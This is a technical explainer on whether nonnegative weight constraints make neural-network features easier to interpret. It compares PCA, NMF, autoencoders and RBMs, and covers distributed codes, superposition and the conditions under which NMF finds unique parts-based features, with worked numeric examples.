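# Do nonnegative weights make neural-network features easier to read than distributed ones?

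## Hidden units, weights and what it means to read a feature

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple elements. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a mark for each word that occurs in a news story, and the last layer holds the result. The layers between them contain the hidden units. Training, rather than a person, determines what each hidden unit stands for, by adjusting a large set of numbers until the network does its task well. The network can do the task very well even though nobody can say what a given unit is for. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and one of the older ones restricts the sign of the numbers that training may choose.

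### One hidden unit

A hidden unit takes in N numbers and puts out one:

$$h = s\Big(b + \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n v_n\Big)$$

Each v is an input, and each w is a weight, the number by which the unit multiplies that input. The bias b shifts the total up or down, and the function s is then applied to the total. In older networks s is usually the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Many newer networks use the rectified linear function, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result h is the unit's activation. When an input is on, a positive weight pushes the activation up and a negative weight pushes it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the second effect as inhibition of the receiving unit by the sending one.

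Suppose a unit takes three pixels as inputs, with weights of 2, −1 and 3 and a bias of −0.5. An image with only the first two pixels lit gives a total of 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to an activation of 0.62. If the second pixel is switched off, the activation rises to 0.82, even though fewer pixels are lit.

A unit's weights determine how it responds to each input, so they are the natural place to look for its meaning. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so a unit that reads them has 784 weights. Arranging those weights in the same 28-by-28 grid and shading each square by its value gives a picture of the unit's receptive field. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, recommends greyscale for these pictures. He also warns against giving each unit its own scale, which can make a unit with weak weights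 look as distinct as one with strong weights. Papers also differ in how they shade the weights. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization*, draw larger weights darker, so black marks the strongest excitation. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, draw negative weights black and positive ones white, so black marks the strongest inhibition.

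Words aren't arranged in a grid as pixels are, so a text feature is usually shown as a list of the words with the largest weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on about 9,400 news stories from the first half of 1998, using the 1,000 most frequent words, and printed the top fifteen words for four hidden units. The list for the unit they labelled "Asian Economic Crisis" is about as coherent as such lists get, and includes *currency*, *debt*, *investors* and *IMF*. The list for "1998 Winter Olympics" includes *Nagano*, *Olympic* and *games*, but also *Butler*, *Richard* and *inspector*. Richard Butler then headed the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. Nguyen and colleagues find the words under each feature coherent, but a reader who remembers the news of 1998 may see at least two stories under one label. A top-fifteen list also omits every lower-ranked word, including, in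 an ordinary network, all those with negative weights.

A feature is what a hidden unit responds to or contributes, and it is what one tries to read in the picture or the list. The word is now used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several current uses, including a single neuron (another name for a unit), a direction in the space of all activations, and a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network that produces some behaviour. In a model with a single hidden layer, a unit's weights attach directly to pixels or words, so one can read the feature off the weight vector. Much of the work on nonnegative weights began with such models. Deeper in a large network, a unit's weights attach to other hidden units, so they cannot be drawn directly as a picture.

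### Three models that learn features

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the relevant methods and is not a neural network. Its input is a table of numbers with one column per example and one row per measured variable. PCA learns a small number of components, each a list of weights over all the variables, and gives each example a score for each component. It chooses the components so that these scores preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. Adding up the components in proportion to the scores approximates the original data. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, writes this as V ≈ WH, where V is the data, the columns of W are the components, or features, and H holds the scores. PCA allows both positive and negative numbers in W and H. On photographs of faces, its components are ghostly whole-face images known as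 eigenfaces. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) uses the same equation but allows no negative numbers in W or H.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A first set of weights turns the input x into hidden activations, h = s(W₁x + b₁), and a second set turns those into an attempted copy, x̂ = s(W₂h + b₂). Training adjusts both sets to make the average squared difference between x and x̂ small. Copying would be trivial without some constraint, so the designer makes the hidden layer narrow or penalises certain solutions; Hosseini-Asl and colleagues gave their network 196 hidden units for 784 pixels. The useful result is the hidden activations, which are a new description of the input. Each hidden unit has two pictures, which need not look alike: one of the weights leading in (what it responds to) and one of the weights leading out (what it contributes to the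 copy).

In a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) there are also two layers, but the units are random switches. Visible units hold the data, hidden units hold the features, every visible unit connects to every hidden one, and units within a layer do not connect. The network assigns each joint setting of visible units v and hidden units h an energy,

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij}$$

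where the a and b are biases, and settings with lower energy are more probable. It follows that a hidden unit switches on with exactly the probability given by the formula for h above, with the sigmoid as s. The same weights work in reverse, so the hidden units can also switch visible units on and produce a reconstruction. As Hinton explains the usual training rule, one counts how often a visible and a hidden unit are on together when real data drive the network, subtracts how often this happens with the reconstruction, and nudges the weight between them by the difference. What comes out is a probability for each hidden unit and, if wanted, newly generated examples. An RBM has only one set of weights, hence one picture per unit.

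### Two meanings of "distributed"

People who favour nonnegative weights often present them as a fix for distributed features, but "distributed" has more than one meaning. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, Tim van Gelder observed in 1991 that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, were using the term in different ways.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition, which concerns how a network stores items. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items. The opposite is a local representation, which has one unit per item. The appeal of a distributed representation is that it needs fewer units. Ten on-off units can represent ten items if each item has its own unit, but they have 1,023 patterns with at least one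 unit on.

The other usage concerns a single unit's *weights*. If they are non-zero on nearly all inputs, the feature spreads over the whole image or the whole vocabulary, and "global feature" is a better name. Nguyen and colleagues switch quickly between the two usages. They call the RBM's code "fully distributed" and credit it with the large number of patterns, then object that its features are often global and hard to interpret. The objection is fair, but it concerns the weights rather than the patterns that make the code economical.

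Whether a representation is distributed is independent of whether its features are parts-like, meaning that each feature's weights are non-zero only on a small, coherent group of inputs. If a network had one unit for each person in a photo collection, with weights over the entire face, the representation would be local and every feature global. If it had one unit for each kind of pen stroke, each feature would be parts-like, but the representation would be distributed, because a handwritten 2 needs several strokes and some of them also appear in a 3 or a 7. A University of Toronto lecture slide, *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, shows something close to this second case. The hundred units connect to every pixel and have weights of both signs, yet most of the features they learned cover only a small region of the image, and adding together a subset of these features reconstructs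 any 2 very accurately.

Requiring weights to be nonnegative addresses the problem of global features, but it doesn't remove distributed representation, which a code made of parts needs. Hinton and colleagues remarked in 1986 that naming a pattern of units seems harder than naming a single unit. That difficulty remains even when every unit represents a stroke that is easy to recognize.

### Sign and sparsity, weights and activations

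"Nonnegative" needs the same care, because a designer can impose four different constraints: nonnegative weights, sparse weights, nonnegative activations or sparse activations. Sparse means that most entries are zero or close to it.

| | Rule about sign | Rule about sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Penalise every weight below zero | Penalise the summed absolute size of the weights, which drives many to exactly zero |
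| **Activations** | Choose a function s that never returns a negative number | Penalise units that are active more often than a small target rate |

Sigmoid and rectified linear units never have negative activations, even in a network where half the weights are negative. Positive and negative contributions can therefore still cancel each other inside a unit's weighted sum.

Weights and activations can also differ in sparsity. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor with a table of patients and symptoms. Most diseases are rare, so each patient should have few of them (sparse activations), but a single disease may cause many symptoms (dense weights). For pictures of objects, he thinks it may make sense to want both kinds of sparsity, since a given object appears in few images and covers a small part of each. Hinton discusses the two kinds separately and says that each can make a network easier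 to interpret, without restricting signs in either case. He reports that penalising the absolute size of weights often produces strongly localised receptive fields, and that hidden units that are rarely active are typically easier to interpret than units active half the time.

Experiments often combine sparse activation with nonnegative weights. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues train with a loss that has one term to keep each hidden unit's average activation near 0.05 and another that penalises the square of every negative weight. If the resulting features look like parts of the input, we need to test the two terms separately before attributing this to the nonnegative weights.

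To compare sparsity one needs a number for it. Hoyer's measure, for a list x of n numbers, is

$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. It equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same absolute size. For the four weights (3, 4, 0, 0), L₁ is 7, L₂ is 5 and √n is 2, so the sparseness is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. For (3, −4, 0, 0) it is also 0.6. The measure ignores sign, which makes it useful for telling the two properties apart.

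Hoyer's score also ignores position. Twenty strong pixels score the same whether they form a pen stroke or are scattered across the image, so a high score is not enough to make a feature parts-like. The score also depends somewhat on the length of the list. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six criteria and finds that Hoyer's fails only one, invariance under cloning, which requires that repeating a list leave its sparseness unchanged. The list (3, 4, 0, 0) scores 0.60, but (3, 4, 0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0) scores 0.46. This is harmless when comparing units with the same number of inputs, but it is a reason not to compare scores between sets whose images differ in size.

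### What "interpretable" can mean

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations that humans can understand. This definition doesn't specify what is being explained. For a single feature, a person might be able to do at least three things: name it, predict when it will fire, or use it to explain an output of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a neuron that would allow all three. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

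Naming is the easiest of these abilities to acquire and the easiest to get wrong. Someone can look at a receptive field and call it a "nose" without checking whether the unit stays inactive for images without noses. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* makes a related criticism of methods that name a neuron from the inputs that excite it most, which is that they produce a name even if the neuron has no well-defined function.

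One way to test a feature's name is to use it to predict which inputs excite the feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, automates this test. A language model receives up to five of the inputs that most excite a feature and writes a one-sentence description. It then uses the description to sort new examples that excite the feature from random ones. The sorting is scored with F1, a standard measure that is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In early results, adding maps of where the model being studied was attending typically raised the score by about 0.2, so a feature's score depends partly on what information the describing model receives.

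Explaining an output requires intervening on a unit, by switching it off or increasing its activation, and observing how the network's behavior changes. Even this may not show what the unit represents, because a unit can strongly affect the output without encoding the concept it is named after.

Most of the early evidence for nonnegative weights consists of pictures and word lists, so it is evidence about whether people can name the features, and usually those people built the model. Nguyen and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty on negative weights partly by looking at whether the resulting features seemed meaningful. That is a reasonable way to build a useful tool, but it makes the pictures a weaker test of legibility because they were partly selected for being legible.

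In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) argue that keeping neurons' weights at zero or above makes a network's operation easier to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason that does not depend on images. People find factors that add up easier to understand than factors that subtract, and a clinician may be more comfortable with a risk factor that either contributes to a disease or plays no part in it. If they are right, features under the constraint should be easier to name and, on a stronger reading of the claim, easier to predict and to use in explaining outputs. The open questions are whether this happens, how much of any gain comes from the constraint itself and how much from the sparsity that tends to accompany it, and what the network can no longer compute without subtraction.

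## Why features that use every input are hard to explain

Features that use every input are hard to explain for three reasons. First, positive and negative contributions can cancel, so no single contribution shows what their sum represents. Second, the features may be one of infinitely many sets that fit the data equally well. Third, an accurate description of a feature may have to mention nearly every input. Requiring nonnegative weights affects each of these problems differently.

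### Cancellation

In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung compared PCA with NMF on photographs of faces and found that many of PCA's eigenfaces had no obvious visual meaning. They attributed this to PCA's use of both positive and negative values. PCA builds a face by adding some eigenfaces and subtracting others, and these cancel much of each other's contribution. A bright patch in an eigenface therefore need not correspond to a bright patch in a face that uses it.

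A four-pixel example shows the problem. Suppose every image combines two parts, A = (1, 1, 0, 0), which lights the left pair of pixels, and B = (0, 0, 1, 1), which lights the right pair. The two signed features s = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and d = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 can produce both parts, since s + d = A and s − d = B.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
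| **d** | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| **s + d = A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **s − d = B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither s nor d is a part of an image, because s covers the whole image and d has negative brightness on the right, which no image can have. In A, pixels 3 and 4 are dark only because the contributions from s and d cancel. The score on s is 1 for both A and B, so it doesn't help a reader work out which pair is lit. With four pixels, the reader can look up the score on d and add the contributions, but nobody can do that by eye with dozens of eigenfaces and several hundred pixels.

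Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to determine which inputs mainly make up a hidden unit's feature, because positive incoming weights add and negative ones subtract. A unit with weights d has a weighted sum of zero for a blank image, for a fully lit one and for (1, 0, 1, 0). Its activation is therefore the same whether there is no input or plenty of input that cancels out.

A weight vector with mixed signs can still be readable. The feature d is a simple edge detector, whose sum is positive when the left pair is brighter than the right. But mixed signs make it hard to tell which inputs account for a particular activation and what several features add up to.

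### Many equivalent sets of features

In the equation V ≈ WH, which PCA and NMF share, one can insert any invertible matrix R between the features W and the scores H:

$$WH = (WR)(R^{-1}H)$$

so the features in WR, with suitably adjusted scores, reproduce the data exactly as well as those in W. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* calls this rotational ambiguity and notes that it allows infinitely many pairs of factors, although R can stretch and skew as well as rotate.

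The four-pixel features are related in just this way. With A and B as the columns of W, the matrix

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into s and d. Its inverse turns an image's scores on the parts, a and b, into a + b and a − b. Every reconstruction stays the same, so no amount of data could favour the parts on grounds of fit. Nor could it favour s and d over A + 3B and A − 5B, which nobody would propose as an explanation of anything.

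PCA removes the ambiguity by requiring that each component in turn capture as much of the remaining variation as possible, that the weight vectors be at right angles, and that the scores be uncorrelated (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006, *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*). Only one set of components meets these conditions, apart from flipped signs, unless two components have equal variance. Uncorrelated scores also let an analyst discuss one component without referring to the others.

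None of these conditions concerns meaning, though. Suppose that A and B both appear in 40% of images, neither appears in another 40%, and each appears alone in 10%. PCA, which first subtracts the average image, then returns s as its first component, with 80% of the variation, and d as its second, with 20%. The part A, scaled to the same length as s, would capture only 50%. Because the parts tend to occur together, a feature that covers both captures more of the variation than either part does. Any positive correlation between the parts has the same effect. If they are uncorrelated, s, d and the two parts all capture equal shares, so PCA's conditions don't favor s and d over the parts.

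Analysts often respond by rotating the components after PCA has found them. According to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, the aim is to bring the weights close to 0 or 1 so that only the most relevant variables need interpreting. In this example, a 45° rotation turns s and d back into A and B, apart from their scale, without changing the total variance captured. But many rotations are possible, so the analyst loses the single answer that PCA provided. The scores on A and B are also correlated, at 0.6. This correlation is unavoidable because, as Zou and colleagues point out, only the ordinary components have both perpendicular weight vectors and uncorrelated scores. An analyst could find the right rotation here by looking for zeros, without any rule about sign.

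PCA's conditions also fit real networks poorly. Barez and colleagues argue that much of the interesting information in a network's activations depends on context, which overall variance does not capture. They also object that the underlying features often overlap instead of lying at right angles. They report that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most other methods both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output.

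This ambiguity applies much less to hidden units than to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the following weights by M⁻¹, gives an identical model in which each position in the list holds something else. There is thus no reason to expect a single position to mean anything. Each hidden unit, however, applies its function s to its own total, so in general the next layer's weights can't undo a mixing of the totals. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which may encourage features to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. The argument from ambiguity is therefore strong against PCA and much weaker against the global features that Nguyen and colleagues found in an ordinary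 RBM.

### Long descriptions

Every principal component is a weighted sum of all the original variables, and the weights are typically non-zero. Zou and colleagues had gene data in mind, where a table may cover 10,000 genes. Describing one component fully would then take 10,000 weights.

People usually treat small weights as zero and name the feature after the large ones. Zou and colleagues warn that this can mislead. For example, suppose 20 genes have a weight of 1 and the other 9,980 have a weight of 0.01. If all the genes are equally active, the top 20 contribute 20 to the total and the rest contribute 99.8. A summary that mentions only the top 20 therefore leaves out five-sixths of the total. Listing the top fifteen words for a text feature can mislead in the same way. No cut-off helps with s and d, because their weights are all the same size.

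A feature with many non-zero weights can still have a short description. "Overall brightness" describes s completely, and a doctor has no trouble understanding a disease that causes many symptoms, as in Hoyer's example. Having many weights makes a feature hard to explain when they follow no pattern simpler than the full list, as seems to be the case for many eigenfaces.

### The case for distributed codes

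The capacity of a distributed code grows quickly with the number of units. K on-off units have 2^K configurations, counting the one with every unit off, so each extra unit doubles the number of configurations, whereas in a local code it adds only one more item.

Hinton and colleagues found a more surprising economy in what they called coarse coding. Suppose a network must record a point described by k continuous properties, such as the position and orientation of an edge. Each of n units switches on whenever the point falls within its own zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. The accuracy of the whole code is then proportional to

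$$n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

With six properties, doubling the radius of the zone each unit responds to makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. Giving every small zone its own unit yields accuracy proportional only to the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of properties. Someone who studies the coarse units one at a time will find each one vague and miss how precise they are together.

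Similar patterns also let a network generalise. In another of their examples, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units that represent chimpanzees. Gorillas share many of those units, so the network's estimate for gorillas rises too. But coarse coding works only when the things it represents are sparse. If many points are present at once, several fall into each zone and the pattern no longer shows which points are present.

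A network may also represent meaning in directions rather than in single units. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across units, and Elhage and colleagues use "feature" mainly for input properties represented this way. In word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" serves as a gender direction, so here subtraction produces something readable.

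*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two units that each respond to one property. Rotating the code by 45° makes both units respond to both properties without losing information. Someone who examines the units one by one will then call them polysemantic, even though the two clean features can still be found by examining the right directions. A and B are related to s and d in the same way.

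A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

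Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so if two neighbouring features are both fully on, reading along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features. A rectified linear function of h recovers the first feature, and the same function of −h recovers the second. The code fails only when both features are on, since h is then zero. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on in one of every 400 inputs.

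If large networks store features in superposition, they have too few units for any set of units to match the features one to one. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite recent findings that the models' widest layers are already relatively readable. Polysemantic units are weak evidence for superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, some models develop them even when every feature could have had its own dimension. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the inputs that most activate a trained neuron show coherent patterns about as often as those that most activate a random direction. This is evidence that neither units nor directions are easy to name.

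### What a rule about sign would change

If a unit's inputs and weights are all nonnegative, their contributions cannot cancel, so a weighted sum of zero means that every input with a positive weight is off. A later layer with signed weights can still cancel features against each other. For example, it can subtract the feature (1, 1, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 1, 1) to get B, although neither feature contains a negative number. This is why NMF requires the scores as well as the features to be nonnegative.

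The rule excludes d and narrows the choice among equivalent sets of features, but it does not always leave only one. If some images show A alone and others show B alone, then A and B are the only nonnegative pair that reproduces the data, apart from their order and scale. But if every image contains both parts, and neither is more than twice as bright as the other, then (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) fit just as well without negative numbers, and each covers the whole image. According to Barez and colleagues, the general guarantee requires each feature to appear in at least one sufficiently pure example.

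The feature s uses every pixel even though it satisfies the nonnegativity rule, so nonnegativity alone doesn't make a description shorter. Nguyen and colleagues expect competition among inputs to shorten descriptions, because they think it drives many weights to zero when none can be negative.

Distributed codes can still be compact with nonnegative units, since K units have 2^K on-off patterns. But nonnegativity rules out some of the arrangements that make superposition work. Shi and colleagues place three features 120° apart in a plane. When only one feature is on, all the interference is negative, so a rectified linear function recovers that feature exactly by setting negative totals to zero. Nonnegative directions are never more than 90° apart, so interference between them is never negative, and a network would need some other way to remove it, such as a negative bias.

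## How additive factorization finds parts, and when it fails

NMF is the simplest model for studying what a sign constraint does by itself, because it has one layer, no biases and no function s. Researchers still use it as a baseline for autoencoders with nonnegative weights, and some apply it to the activations of much larger networks. It finds easily named parts in some data but returns whole faces in other data. The theory of when the features are unique explains much of this difference.

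### The factorization and its updates

The data table V has n rows and m columns, one row per pixel and one column per image, and no negative entries. The user chooses the number of features r, and the task is to find two tables such that

$$V \approx WH,\qquad W_{ia}\ge 0,\quad H_{a\mu}\ge 0$$

As in PCA, the columns of W are the features and H contains the scores. Since r is usually much smaller than n and m, a few features have to reconstruct many images, which works only if they capture recurring patterns.

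Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give two ways to measure the fit. One is the squared error, the sum of (V − WH)² over all entries. The other is a divergence,

$$D = \sum_{i,\mu}\Big(V_{i\mu}\log\frac{V_{i\mu}}{(WH)_{i\mu}} - V_{i\mu} + (WH)_{i\mu}\Big)$$

which is also zero only for a perfect match. For the squared error, their method starts from random positive numbers and repeats two updates:

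$$H_{a\mu}\leftarrow H_{a\mu}\,\frac{(W^{T}V)_{a\mu}}{(W^{T}WH)_{a\mu}},\qquad W_{ia}\leftarrow W_{ia}\,\frac{(VH^{T})_{ia}}{(WHH^{T})_{ia}}$$

In the first update, the numerator measures how well feature a matches the actual image, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the feature matches the image better, its score goes up. The tables contain no negative numbers, so each update multiplies a nonnegative number by a nonnegative ratio, and the result can shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

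The four-pixel images from the previous section can illustrate the updates. Suppose the features are currently the blends (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2), the image is A = (1, 1, 0, 0), and both scores start at 1. The reconstruction is (3, 3, 3, 3), which is too bright. The two features match the image with strengths 4 and 2, and both match the reconstruction with strength 18, so the update multiplies the scores by 4/18 and 2/18. The squared error drops from 26 to 0.79. Ordinary gradient descent would add a fixed multiple of the differences between these strengths, 4 − 18 = −14 and 2 − 18 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the scores would become −0.4 and −0.6, which NMF forbids. Lee and Seung point out that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the subtraction turns into a multiplication.

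If the updates to the scores continue while the features stay fixed, the second score shrinks towards zero and the first settles at 0.4, leaving an error of 0.4. Scores of 2/3 and −1/3 would reproduce A exactly, but NMF doesn't allow negative scores, so the error can fall further only if the features change. The update for W darkens the right-hand pixels of the first feature, which shows how requiring nonnegative scores can push a global feature towards a part.

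Lee and Seung also prove that the update never increases the error. They construct a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals the error at the current scores and lies on or above it everywhere else. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where the true error can be no higher than before. But the descent may end in a local optimum, so two runs from different random starts can produce different features even when the best factorization is unique.

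### Faces and encyclopedia articles

In the 1999 experiments that made NMF famous, Lee and Seung used 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 by 19 pixels. They fitted 49 features with each of three methods. The features and scores from each fit hold about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 pixel values in the photographs.

The first method, vector quantization, allows each face only one feature, with a score of 1, so its features were 49 typical whole faces. PCA produced eigenfaces. The features from NMF covered small areas, and many looked like a mouth, a nose or another part of the face. NMF found several versions of each part, in different positions or shapes, and each face used only some of the 49 features. Most entries in both W and H were close to zero, though the objective has no term that rewards zeros. Lee and Seung found similar parts when they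 replaced the divergence with the squared error, so the choice of error measure doesn't explain the result.

Lee and Seung then applied NMF to 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia, counting how often each of 15,276 words appeared and fitting 200 features. One feature grouped *court*, *government* and *supreme*, another grouped *president*, *congress* and *elected*, and NMF combined both to represent the article on the United States Constitution. The word *lead* had a high weight in two features, one with *copper* and *steel* and another with *person*, *rules* and *law*. Lee and Seung took this as a sign that NMF can separate two meanings of a word. However, they printed word lists for only six of the 200 features, and few readers could name a topic for the one containing *person*, *example*, *time* and *people*.

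Hoyer reproduced the face result on the same photographs, and Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, also obtained facial parts from 13,232 larger images. Lee and Seung warned that success with faces and text doesn't imply success with every collection, such as images of objects seen from very different angles or objects with many moving joints. They expected such cases to need several levels of hidden variables. Nonnegativity might help there too, but they did not claim it would be sufficient.

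### What dark pixels determine

The four-pixel images also show why parts can emerge. Suppose there are two features, one image is A alone, and another is B = (0, 0, 1, 1) alone. Pixels 3 and 4 are dark in the first image, and since nothing can cancel, every feature that contributes to that image must be dark there too. Likewise, every feature that contributes to the second image must be dark at pixels 1 and 2. A feature that contributed to both would be dark everywhere, so one feature must equal A and the other B, up to scale.

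Now suppose the only images are the blends (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2). At least three pairs of features reproduce them exactly without a negative number:

| Features | Scores for (2, 2, 1, 1) | Scores for (1, 1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3) | 5/8 and 1/8 | 1/8 and 5/8 |
| (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

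Infinitely many others lie in between. The blends in the last row are global but have the sparsest scores of the three, so a preference for sparse scores would favour them over the parts.

Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give an exact test for two features. The factorization is unique, apart from order and scale, if and only if each feature has a non-zero pixel where the other has a zero, and each occurs in some image without the other. A and B meet the first condition in both collections. The blended images fail the second because every one contains both parts.

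Sometimes the data determine one feature but not the other. If the two images are A and A + B, the dark pixels of the first image force one feature to be A. The other can be B, all four pixels lit equally, or anything in between. A person could not tell from pictures of the features alone that one is reliable and the other is arbitrary.

Gillis and Rajkó state that a factorization into more than two features can be unique only if no feature's support (the set of pixels where it is non-zero) contains another's. Suppose a whole-face feature covers every pixel of a nose feature. One can then subtract a little of the nose from the whole face and raise the nose's score in each image to compensate. The features change, but the images stay the same and nothing becomes negative.

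A factorization with a feature covering every pixel is therefore never unique. Whatever meaning someone reads into that feature, another set of features fits equally well. The condition also applies to the scores, so no part can be present in every image that contains some other part. A single "nose" feature used in every photograph would break this rule. Lee and Seung's features at least partly avoid the problem because they include several noses, and each face uses only some of them.

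### Donoho and Stodden's swimmers

Donoho and Stodden (2003) gave the first general conditions in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Since brightness is never negative, all the points lie in one corner of the space, and on the walls of that corner some pixel is zero. The images that a set of features can produce by addition form a cone, with one edge through each feature. Factorizing the data exactly means finding a cone that contains all the images and stays inside the corner.

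If the images are all far from the walls, where a pixel's value is zero, the cone can be widened or narrowed, and many sets of features will fit. Donoho and Stodden conclude that the features are not unique when every pixel in every image has some minimum brightness above zero. The way Lee and Seung prepared the faces may therefore have helped them. They scaled the pixel values to a mean and standard deviation of 0.25 and then clipped negative values, so every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the mean became zero.

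*Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) later gave an exception to this conclusion, a 6-by-6 table of positive numbers that has only one factorization into three features. The features and scores in that factorization contain zeros. With more than two features, then, zeros in the factors can be enough to make a factorization unique, even when the data contains none.

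To get a positive result, Donoho and Stodden describe a collection of images in which an object has P parts and each part can take A positions. They impose three rules:

1. Every image is a sum of parts in particular positions, with no negative numbers.
2. Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which is lit only when that part is in that position.
3. The collection contains every combination of positions, Aᴾ images in all.

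Under these rules only one nonnegative factorization with A × P features exists, and its features are the parts in their various positions.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on artificial 32-by-32-pixel images of a swimmer, a stick figure with a fixed torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images. Lee and Seung's code, set to find 16 features, recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of the features also contained faint copies of the torso, which Donoho and Stodden call ghosts.

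The ghosts are to be expected because the torso is in every image. Every image shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so if all four left-arm features include the torso, every image receives the torso exactly once and the fit is perfect. The fit is equally good if the right-arm features include the torso instead, or if the features for the four limbs share it in any proportion. Adding a seventeenth feature for the torso wouldn't determine which features include it either, because the new feature would be present in every image that contains any given limb position.

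Photographs of people rarely come close to satisfying the third rule. If faces had five parts with ten versions each, covering every combination would take 100,000 photographs, and Lee and Seung had 2,429. But the rules are sufficient rather than necessary, so the features may not be arbitrary even when the data break the rules.

### Uniqueness without pure examples

Later theory relaxes these demands. The simplest general condition is separability. The scores are separable if each feature appears alone in at least one image, and the features are separable if each has at least one pixel to itself. If both are separable, the factorization is unique, but Gillis and Rajkó note that most data sets don't satisfy both conditions.

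Fu and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition. Take the score lists of all the images and consider every list that one can make by adding them together in nonnegative amounts. The result must include every nonnegative list x of r scores for which

$$L_1(x) \ge \sqrt{r-1}\;L_2(x)$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the same two quantities as in Hoyer's sparseness measure. A further technical requirement excludes borderline cases. Among the lists that just meet the inequality are those in which one feature is absent and the other r − 1 are equally strong. So for each part there must be images that lack it, and these images must be varied enough to add up, with suitable weights, to equal amounts of everything else. With three or more features, no part needs to appear alone. With two features, lacking one part means showing the other alone, which brings back the exact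 test above.

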